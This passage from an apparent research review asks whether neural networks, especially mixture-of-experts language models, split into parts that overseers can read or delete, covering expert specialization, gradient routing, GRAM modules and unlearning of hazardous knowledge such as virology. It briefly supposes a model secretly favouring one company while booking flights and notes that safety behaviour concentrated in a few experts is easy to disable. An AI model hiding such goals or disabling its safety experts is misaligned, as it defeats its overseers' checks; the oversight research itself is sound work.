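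The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because it rests on retrieval tests. For vision, the researchers found an image's nearest neighbours within one subspace and checked whether they showed the same scene or had the same artistic style. In a model called Swin-Base, searching the style subspace returned 16 times as many style matches as searching the content subspace after a general linear map, but only 1.1 times as many when the researchers just sorted the neurons into groups. Small language models showed a similar separation between grammar and meaning. The information was therefore separable, but nobody switched off the content subspace to see whether the model stopped recognizing objects and could still judge textures. Saha and colleagues propose that test as a next step.

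If such tests succeed, a hidden subspace could be nearly as useful to an overseer as a visible block. With the right map, an engineer could transform the network's activity, read or remove the relevant part, and transform the rest back. But finding the map is difficult. Saha and colleagues knew which two functions they wanted to separate and had examples of each, while an overseer looking for an unknown goal has none. The map might also need updating after every round of training.

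### Penalties that favour separation

Developers could also change training so that separate parts are easier to find. Qian and colleagues did this by adding noise to neurons. Their network received four numbers and had to apply a different function to each, so an ideal network would have four separate channels. Ordinary training mixed the channels, and so did training with equal noise in every neuron. When the noise increased with a neuron's activity, as it does in brains, the connections formed four modules.

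The difference comes from the scrambling operation A. Adding equal noise to every neuron has the same effect as a common penalty on the sum of the squared connection strengths, and a rotation doesn't change that sum. For example, two separate connections of strength 1 have squares that sum to 2. Rotating them gives four connections with strengths of about 0.71 or −0.71, whose squares also sum to 2. The penalty therefore doesn't push training toward separate channels.

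Noise that grows with activity acts like a different penalty, equal to each neuron's activity times the squared strength of its outgoing connections. Like the connection penalty in evolved networks, it can penalize mixing. Qian and colleagues also derived a version without random noise, which avoids slowing learning the way noise does.

The method has limits even on such simple tasks. Stronger noise made the network more modular but less accurate. Modules did not appear in a purely linear network, and the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. Each module also processed a separate input. A world model and an evaluator work on the same input, so the method might not separate them.

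### Taking a finished network apart

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary trained networks can be divided at all. They took networks that sort inputs into categories and tried to extract a smaller network for each category, without changing the original parameters. To pass their test, the small networks together had to do three things:

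- disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs it found hardest to classify
- overlap by no more than half, where overlap means the share of two networks' combined neurons that both use
- each be at least 30% smaller than the original

A small version of the language model BERT passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Its parts had about 5% disagreement with the original model, and the largest overlap between parts was 36%. The same kind of model failed when it sorted news stories into four categories, with 21% disagreement, and two vision models also failed. Whenever the researchers made the parts more distinct, the parts agreed less with the original.

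Checking the behaviour of small networks isn't enough to tell whether they are separate. One common method for shrinking networks produced 14 small networks whose outputs differed from the BERT model's on only 1% of hard inputs. But these networks overlapped by up to 99%, making them near-copies of one network, so editing any neuron in one would probably have changed a neuron that all the others depended on.

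Lee and colleagues think the vision models failed because they spread information about each category across many shared features. That may be right, but the search could also have overlooked a good division. Their method assigned whole neurons, or whole groups of them, to each part, so it could miss separate subspaces like those in the tanh networks, where dividing by neuron also found no separation.

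## Do the experts in language models specialize in ways an overseer can use?

Many large language models are already divided into parts, so an overseer wouldn't have to extract them as Lee and colleagues tried to do. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If each expert specialized in a subject, such as law or chemistry, an overseer could follow what a model was working on by watching which experts it used, and could perhaps remove a dangerous ability by deleting an expert.

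Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that developers adopted mixtures of experts mainly for efficiency, because a model can store a great deal while using only a fraction of its parameters on each token. Developers didn't choose the design to make oversight easier. It has become the usual choice. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) checked one public ranking in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* and found that the ten best models with published designs were all mixtures of experts.

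### How a layer chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer processes each token in five steps:

1. The token arrives as a hidden state x, a list of numbers that represents the token and its context.
2. The router multiplies x by a table of learned values, which gives one score for each expert.
3. The router keeps the experts with the highest scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of these studies examine, it keeps 8 out of 128.
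4. It converts their scores into weights gᵢ, which usually add up to 1. Every other expert gets a weight of zero.
5. Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer adds up the weighted results:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. The standard conversion makes their weights proportional to e² and e¹, or about 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer outputs y = 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). The other two experts don't process this token. The next layer has its own router and experts, so its expert 1 has no special connection to expert 1 in this layer.

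Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and nobody assigns them subjects. Without some correction, routers tend to send almost everything to a few experts and leave the rest untrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty, which Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give in its standard form:

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

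Here N is the number of experts, and α is a small number such as 0.01. In a batch, the set of examples processed before each parameter update, fᵢ is the share that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. If four experts share the work equally, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with probability 1, the value is 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. The penalty pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, whether or not that produces experts that people can understand.

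### Evidence that experts are easier to read

Herbst and colleagues compared six mixture models with six dense ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 58 concepts, such as verbs, loops in computer code and fractions in LaTeX typesetting code. Each probe used the activity of a single neuron at first, and then of groups of up to 64. One neuron was often almost enough to detect a concept in the mixture models, but it usually did much worse in the dense models, where the probe needed several. The mixture model OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters on each token.

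The comparison gives the mixture models an advantage, though. For each concept, the researchers took the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert anywhere in a mixture model. In the OLMoE comparison, the dense model had 32 chances to score well, one for each layer, while OLMoE had 1,024, from 16 layers of 64 experts. Scores vary partly by luck, so the best of 1,024 will tend to be higher than the best of 32, even if a typical expert is no clearer than a typical layer.

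The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it. If those tokens were mostly verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" would score well because of the router's sorting, even if no neuron clearly tracked verbs, unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after filtering.

Taking the best expert makes sense for Herbst and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare the clearest representation in each kind of model. An overseer looking for a neuron that tracks a known concept also benefits from having more places to look. But the result doesn't show that a typical expert is readable. The same problem affects their finding that neurons are clearer in models that use a smaller share of their experts, because those models also tend to have more experts to choose from. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, has 256 in total, while Qwen3, which scored higher,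 has 6,144.

Chaudhari and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring entire networks. They trained toy networks to compress 100 made-up features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Among networks with the same total number of parameters, the dense network packed the most features into each dimension, so it had the most superposition, and networks with more experts had less. The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately, but that advantage shrank as the number of experts grew. This comparison is better evidence that sparse routing itself reduces superposition, although none of the networks had more than 20 dimensions in total.

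Herbst and colleagues then described hundreds of entire experts. One language model read 20 passages in which an expert had an especially large effect and described the expert in one sentence. A second model used that description to judge whether each of 20 new passages came from the expert, as half of them did. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, another continued patents and legal documents, and a third dealt with Iran's provinces and districts. The researchers concluded that experts mostly perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

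The researchers checked 30 of the descriptions on new sentences. In "the elephant in the room", for instance, the expert should have become active at "the" and made "room" more likely. On most sentences written to match its description, the expert was among the main contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. We can learn little from that 80%, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so choosing experts at random would leave a given one out 87.5% of the time.

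A harder test gave much lower scores. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested each description on 15 passages from the expert and 85 from elsewhere, and required the description to fit the context. Descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method averaged 0.38 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of them scored zero. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly because answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on the first test but 0.26 on the second. The second test also measured how well the descriptions predicted when the router selects an expert, but they were based on passages where the expert had the most effect.

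Even so, describing an expert from its most striking passages can mislead. Herbst and colleagues report on an expert whose description mentioned verbs of achievement and overcoming, apparently because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out. The expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the description identified only a tenth of its passages. An overseer who relied on the description would have expected the expert to be inactive on most of the passages it handled.

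### The same experts for every subject

If experts specialized by subject, a model should use different ones for law and for physics. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested this on Qwen3, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of a standard multiple-choice exam into nine areas and listed the experts with the most routing weight in each area. To measure the overlap between two lists, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models.

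Researchers call the experts that rank high in nearly every area a "standing committee". In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 experts received 70% of the routing weight. The committees in OLMoE and Qwen3 consistently handled words like "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many other experts depending on the context. When the researchers blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, the model's share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% for the three layers they highlight. They didn't compare this with blocking other heavily used experts, so the result shows that the committee matters but not that it has a special role.

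Some of the overlap may come from the exam. The researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions in a fixed format are likely to end similarly whatever their subject. As a check, they ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web passages in ten languages. Again, between one and four experts in each reported layer took a large share of the routing weight, from 12% to 66%, but most of these experts were different from those in the exam. In the 14 layers with published results for both kinds of text, the exam and web committees shared one member in eight layers and none in the other six. The model's reliance on a few experts therefore looks general, but the text affects which experts it relies on.

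### Why one expert handles unrelated things

Lasy and colleagues studied single experts instead of groups. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as a mention of spices. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning.

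An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if the expert has a single subject, and into about 17 if the features are a random assortment. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in GPT-OSS-20B, in the deepest layer the researchers tested in each model. One cluster may be too strict a standard, since a subject like medicine could cover several. But some experts responded to things with no obvious connection, such as instructions in the programming language C and names of herbs and spices.

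Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such mixtures. The first is that features that rarely appear together are less likely to interfere with each other when they share an expert than features that often do. Recipes rarely contain C code, for example, so an expert that handles both seldom has to process them at once, and what it has learned about one rarely disturbs the other. Researchers use the same reasoning to explain superposition in neurons.

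The second reason is load balancing. Suppose a batch consists mostly of medical articles. Sending them all to one medical expert would make the penalty high, so training pushes the router to spread them across many experts. If the next batch is mostly about law, training pushes the router to spread that text across the same experts, so each expert learns a little medicine and a little law.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, derived a mathematical version of this argument. They write each hidden state as

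x = μ + ξ

where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξ is what distinguishes this one. The router multiplies x by its table P, so the scores are Pμ + Pξ. If Pμ gives one expert a higher score, it does so for every token, and too many tokens go to that expert. Load balancing therefore pushes Pμ towards the same value for all experts. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which ones are highest, so the router ends up ignoring μ. In a batch of medical text, μ would include whatever marks the text as medical, which is the very signal a router would need to pick out a medical expert.

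The proof uses a simplified model, but the researchers saw the predicted effect in GPT-OSS-20B, whose router suppressed the shared part of the hidden states. They didn't see it in models balanced without this penalty. The argument also depends on each batch covering few subjects. OLMoE trained on batches of about four million tokens, which should cover many subjects. Load balancing may therefore explain its mixed experts less well, unless the developers computed the penalty over smaller pieces of each batch.

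### When routing doesn't follow meaning

Because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and mostly go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models. They conclude that specialization comes from which hidden states lie close together, rather than from the router. Text from different subjects often produces different hidden states, which explains why earlier researchers found experts that seemed to specialize in code or mathematics. But similarity between hidden states need not match what a person would consider similar.

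One set of tests compared the experts that three mixture-of-experts models used on solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 different AI models. Two solutions to the same problem by different AI models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts. Solutions to different problems by the same AI model shared about as many. The choice of experts apparently depended on how a solution was written at least as much as on which problem it solved.

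Routing can also change once a model starts to answer. In some later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. When the researchers removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but rose substantially on text that included the answers. An overseer who had tested only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those 40 experts hardly mattered.

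The cause may be the standard format in which GPT-OSS-20B begins its answers, since a comparable model without reasoning training didn't show the same collapse. Whatever the cause, an audit of routing has to cover the text a model generates as well as the text it is given.

### Different measurements, different answers

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Herbst and colleagues asked whether a mixture model contains neurons that track a concept. Lasy and colleagues asked what makes the router choose an expert. Both could be right, because a single expert might have one neuron that clearly tracks C code and another that tracks spices. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured which experts got the most routing weight at the end of a question. Those experts could handle grammar and phrasing while less-used experts hold specialized knowledge.

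The router can also select an expert that contributes little. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what experts add to a layer's output. The output is a weighted sum, so they could calculate how much of each feature's activity came from each expert. In one layer of Qwen3, the router gave its top choice an average of 23% of the weight, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. In each of the three layers they studied, between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one expert that supplied, on average, at least a fifth of the positive contributions.

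They then sampled up to 2,000 features that each expert dominated in this sense and had a language model describe them. Four experts from one layer stood out:

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features on the theme | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Web page design and code | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

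This is the strongest evidence so far that experts in an ordinary language model have recognizable specialties, and it comes from one of the models in which Wang, Xu and colleagues found a committee. But some experts didn't specialize in a single subject. Expert 72 combined algorithms with exercise and health, and more than a quarter of the experts in the layer fell into groups such as punctuation and document structure, which aren't subjects in the usual sense.

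Zhuo and colleagues may have found clearer specialties than Lasy and colleagues because they looked at what experts output rather than what triggers them. The number of experts may also matter. Qwen3 has 128 in each layer, while OLMoE has 64 and GPT-OSS-20B has 32, so each expert in Qwen3 may have less to cover. Applying both methods to the same model would help separate these explanations.

Ye and colleagues argue that the unit to study is a token's path through successive experts, rather than the individual expert. They followed tokens through nine consecutive layers of GPT-OSS-20B and recorded the top expert in each. Tokens that took the same path usually had related meanings, even across languages. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea, and another the brand names Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald. In Qwen3, a colon took different paths depending on whether it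 introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also describes paths that mostly carry punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said".

Paths may be the best thing to read, but they are harder to edit. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and each expert belongs to about 1.1 trillion of them. An engineer who disabled the experts along one path would also disrupt every other path that uses any of those experts.

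Removing an expert just because another one looks similar would also be a mistake. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) studied six models and found that the inputs of different experts overlapped heavily. Inputs sent to two different experts differed about as much as inputs sent to the same expert. Yet the experts that the router chose fitted each token better than comparable alternatives did. In three of the models, adding the lower-ranked chosen experts improved the prediction of the next token in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

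### What routing can tell an overseer

The most direct evidence that people can edit a named expert comes from a small model in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026). The model has eight layers of 1,024 unusually simple experts, each of which responds to one pattern and adds one pattern to the output. Ternovtsii and Bilak judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, for example in European capitals or words like "before" and "after", and about 65% to be moderately mixed.

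Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Rewriting a geographic expert's output pattern lowered that probability by 46% and didn't affect unrelated prompts, which is close to what an overseer would want from an edit. But blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words like "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. A correct label therefore doesn't guarantee that editing an expert will have an effect. The model is also tiny by current standards, with about 80 million parameters.

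In larger models, an overseer can already learn a lot from experts. Measuring their contributions can show that a model is drawing on Java or geometry, and following paths through them can show how it is using a word. Some safety-related behaviour also appears to be concentrated in a few experts, which makes it easier to find but also easier to disable. These experts probably have other functions too. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often responds to Spanish may still be used mostly for other things, so removing it would affect more than the model's Spanish.

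Overseers also can't assume that experts will become easier to understand as models improve. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces an index of expert specialization and reports that the index doesn't keep rising as a model improves during training.

None of these studies located a goal. Their labels describe kinds of text, words or operations, which a model can use to pursue almost any aim. If a language model were booking the business trips, an expert for airline names might become active whenever it compared flights. An overseer could then see that the model was processing airline names, but not whether it was trying to find the cheapest flight or to favour one company.

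## Can training keep functions in separate modules?

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router can spread one subject across all the experts, and load balancing may encourage this. Several groups have recently changed the training process so that related knowledge collects in one part of the network. Their methods differ mainly in how much labeling people must do before training starts.

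### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, used no subject labels. They reasoned that the words in a document usually concern one subject, so they made all of a document's tokens share a limited pool of experts. In each layer, their method takes four steps:

1. The router gives every token a probability for each expert, as usual.
2. The method averages these probabilities over the whole document.
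3. The experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. Each token uses its preferred experts from the pool and can't use any others.

Suppose a layer has four experts, a pool holds two, and each token uses one. If the experts' average probabilities across a document are 0.40, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.12, the pool consists of experts 1 and 3. A token in that document with probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 would normally go to expert 2, but the pool restricts it to expert 3. Expert 3 therefore learns from a token it would otherwise have missed, because its average across the document is higher than expert 2's.

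Load balancing conflicts with keeping each document to its own pool of experts if developers compute the penalty over only a few documents, and training becomes unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min computed the penalty over many documents at once, so different documents had to use different experts while each document kept to its own pool. They also picked a random pool size for each document, because a model trained with a single size worked badly with any other.

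Their model, also called EMO, has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them on each token. They trained it on a trillion tokens, along with an ordinary model of the same design. For each exam subject, such as physics or history, they found the experts that the router used most on sample questions and deleted the rest. EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts left and by about 3 points with 12.5% left. The ordinary model's accuracy fell by about 10 and 15 points.

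With all its experts in place, EMO did slightly worse than the ordinary model on four of five sets of tests:

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

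Wang, Bhagia and Min describe EMO as matching the ordinary model. The differences are small, but EMO also trailed on the same four rows in a shorter training run, so they are probably real. On the mathematics problems, EMO's score is about a seventh lower than the ordinary model's.

The researchers also sorted tokens into 32 groups by which experts the router preferred for them. EMO's groups had themes such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, while the ordinary model's groups had themes such as prepositions and definite articles. The groups' match with subjects that people recognize is the more interesting finding, because the training rule explains only why tokens from one document end up together. The match was much weaker in the early layers.

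An overseer would also want to test whether deleting EMO's biology experts removes its biology knowledge. Keeping those experts shows that they are enough to answer biology questions, but other experts may also contain some biology knowledge, so a lot of it might remain after the deletion. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts to block gambling content or risky biomedical knowledge, but they leave this for future work.

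The method's great advantage is that it needs only the boundaries between documents, not subject labels. The research institute Ai2 points out in *EMO* (2026), its announcement of the model, that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that they fix the model's divisions in advance. Without labels, though, nobody can decide beforehand that virology will be kept in one part of the model.

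### Choosing which parameters learn

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that gives people that choice by changing how a network learns from its errors. In ordinary training, an error signal passes backwards through the network and determines how each parameter changes. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a mask, usually 1 where the researchers want learning and 0 where they don't. The mask depends on the data, so different kinds of text can update different sets of parameters. The network still uses all its parameters to make each prediction.

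In one test, researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the rest, and added a penalty that discouraged the network from using more numbers than it needed. A separate network that saw only the second 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The two sets separated cleanly even though the skills they require overlap so heavily that a network trained on only one set can redraw the other quite well.

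A second test used a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers let the model learn only through one of the many numbers passed between its layers. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted learning for those words. Raising the number made the model write about California.

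### Why unlabelled data follows

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps. Routing a few labelled examples creates features in the chosen region that are useful for a broader subject. Those features then help the network predict related, unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, so training is less likely to produce the same features elsewhere in the network.

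An example with two parameters shows how training can keep most of a function in one place. Suppose a network predicts a + b, the right answer is 1, and both parameters start at 0. Ordinary training changes them equally, so each ends at 0.5. Suppose instead that labelled examples first train a alone until it reaches 0.9. When unlabelled examples arrive, training splits the remaining error of 0.1 equally between the two, giving a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. Deleting a then removes nearly everything the network learned.

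This works only if a module takes part in predicting the unlabelled examples. In DEMix, an older design, only one module per layer processes any given text, and Cloud and colleagues found no absorption there.

Absorption matters because people rarely label everything. Data filtering, the usual way to keep a subject out of a model, removes documents on that subject before training, but the model still learns from any that the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with routing on children's stories, aiming to remove what a small model had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing the labelled ones to extra neurons and then deleting those neurons removed more than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

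The damage was worse in a larger model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on weapons-related biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two of the biology texts. The remaining increase was 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. The deletion had therefore removed something specific to biology, but this could be seen only after the repair.

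### Blocking updates more strictly

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this side effect with a variant called selective gradient masking. The earlier method blocked the error signal partway through the network, which also distorted the updates of parameters further back. The new one calculates every parameter's update normally and then cancels the unwanted ones. It treats three kinds of text differently:

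| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Only the designated ones |
| Labelled as other text | All except the designated ones | All except the designated ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle row teaches the model to manage without the designated parameters, so deleting them later does less harm.

The researchers tested how much knowledge leaks out of the designated parameters by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the designated parameters, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was lower in larger models, though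 the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly new text would change each group of parameters if nothing were masked. Spanish text would mostly have changed the Spanish parameters, as the theory predicts. The evidence was weaker for the other parameters, which would have changed almost as much for Spanish text as for English. They suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

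A more realistic test tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 4% of the text. One comparison model was trained without the biology articles, and another without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. At the same level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either of them. This makes sense because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology. The narrow filter left that biology in, while the broad one also removed everything else in those articles. Masking let the model learn from them while the designated parameters absorbed part of the biology. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by as much as wasting 5% or 6% of the computing power would.

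### A module for each sensitive subject

Selective masking produces a model with one removable part. A developer might want several, so that a vetted laboratory could use a model's knowledge of virology while other customers could not. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method for this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM:

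1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Together, the groups for one subject form its module. The rest of the network is the core.
2. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
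3. On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it. The core learns only some of the time, and the developer sets how often.
4. When the model is in use, the developer keeps the modules that a customer may have and deletes or switches off the rest.

The labels determine which modules are active, so there is no router. Each layer's output is the core's output plus the outputs of the active modules.

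The researchers scored the results with a "compute ratio", the fraction of its full training run that an ordinary model needs to become as good as the model being tested. A score of 1 means the two models are equally good at the end of training, and 0.5 means the tested model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through.

Their first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules, and the other 44 trained the core. For comparison, the researchers trained five separate models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four with one topic each. The average scores were very close:

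| Text | GRAM | Separate filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Topics removed, after an attempt to restore them | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Models scored 0.77 on a removed topic, about the same as the 0.78 scored by models that had never seen it, so the high score doesn't mean the removal failed. Most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from any story. When 20 topics had modules instead of 4, the removed topics scored somewhat higher but stayed well below the kept ones.

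The second experiment was closer to practice, using a model with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens from each of four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for sensitive code. Deleting a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of training. GRAM also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as this filtering did, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge after training lost most of its effect.

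With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Filtering would need 16 runs to produce the same set. The modules also worked together. Virology scores were about the same with all four on as with only the virology module on, although all four had never been on at once during training.

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap in scores between kept and removed subjects grew with size. That is encouraging, but the scores compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In their summary, they caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and a regulator worried about what a model can do would care about the absolute level. They also trained only one model of each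 kind at the two largest sizes.

When every document had a correct label, training a model on filtered data and then adding a small fine-tuned component (LoRA) for each sensitive subject did about as well as GRAM in the main experiments. When the researchers removed half of the labels, filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, and the model still scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. With GRAM, the researchers kept every module on for unlabelled text so that the right one could absorb it, and the model scored only 0.60 on those subjects. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

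The best argument for GRAM is that it can work with missing labels, since real training data never has complete labels. But the researchers removed labels regardless of how hard each document was to classify. In practice, the unlabeled documents are likely to be the unusual ones, such as a forum post that describes a dangerous procedure in everyday language, and a virology module may be less likely to absorb those. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

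### Finer divisions

GRAM needs a group of neurons for each subject, which would be impractical for thousands of subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model from which about six million Wikipedia articles can be removed one by one. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picks the 100 neurons from the pool that are active when the model reads that article. On average, two articles share only one or two of these neurons.

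The shared neurons can learn from every article, but updates from different articles conflict. An article's own neurons get much less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct. The shared neurons do learn facts that many articles repeat. When the researchers switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model mostly lost the facts found only in the first article and kept those also found in others. Its scores were close to those of a model trained without the article.

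Other researchers have tried to make individual experts easier to understand. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built models with 262,144 experts in every layer, hoping each would handle a single concept. To keep the models small, they assembled each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half, giving 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. They report that they could remove knowledge of a subject or a programming language by switching off the relevant experts.

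The labels may still be inaccurate. One expert, labeled "Chemical Compounds", responded to "HClO" and "SO2" but also to the names "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", so it may follow a style of notation more than chemistry. Also, 512 experts share each half, so changing the parameters inside one expert would change hundreds of others. Switching an expert off avoids that problem.

### What separation costs

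Monet's better version scored slightly below ordinary models of about the same size. For the largest pair, the averages were 51.1% for Monet and 52.0% for the ordinary model on questions without worked examples, and 55.0% and 56.7% when the prompt included five examples. EMO and selective masking reduced performance by similarly small amounts. These losses would not rule out a method that made a model much safer, though a company in a close race might still be reluctant to accept them.

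The costs are small partly because the designs don't separate everything. Roland and colleagues measured this by changing how often GRAM's core could learn from text about the four story topics:

| | Core never learns from it | Core always learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topics removed, after an attempt to restore them | 0.78 | 0.97 |

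Strict separation makes the model lose some general ability, even on the topics it is supposed to keep. Deletion accomplishes little if there is no separation, because a small amount of fine-tuning restores almost everything. The main experiments used partial separation, with the core learning from 30% of the labelled text for the stories and 50% for the sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which the general parameters are frozen whenever the model reads sensitive text.

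Doing without a shared core hurts performance far more. In the same story experiment, DEMix scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it kept. Roland and colleagues think this is because each module had to learn basic English separately, in some cases from very little text.

Labeling the data takes additional work, because someone has to decide what counts as virology and sort billions of words accordingly, even if absorption makes up for some mistakes. A developer also can't later delete a subject that wasn't given its own module. EMO avoids both problems but doesn't let developers control where the divisions between modules fall.

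Some knowledge may not divide into separate modules. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a model without its virology module could still work out part of what the module contained. Training on labelled subjects cannot prevent this without also removing knowledge that people want the model to have.

### Does the separation last?

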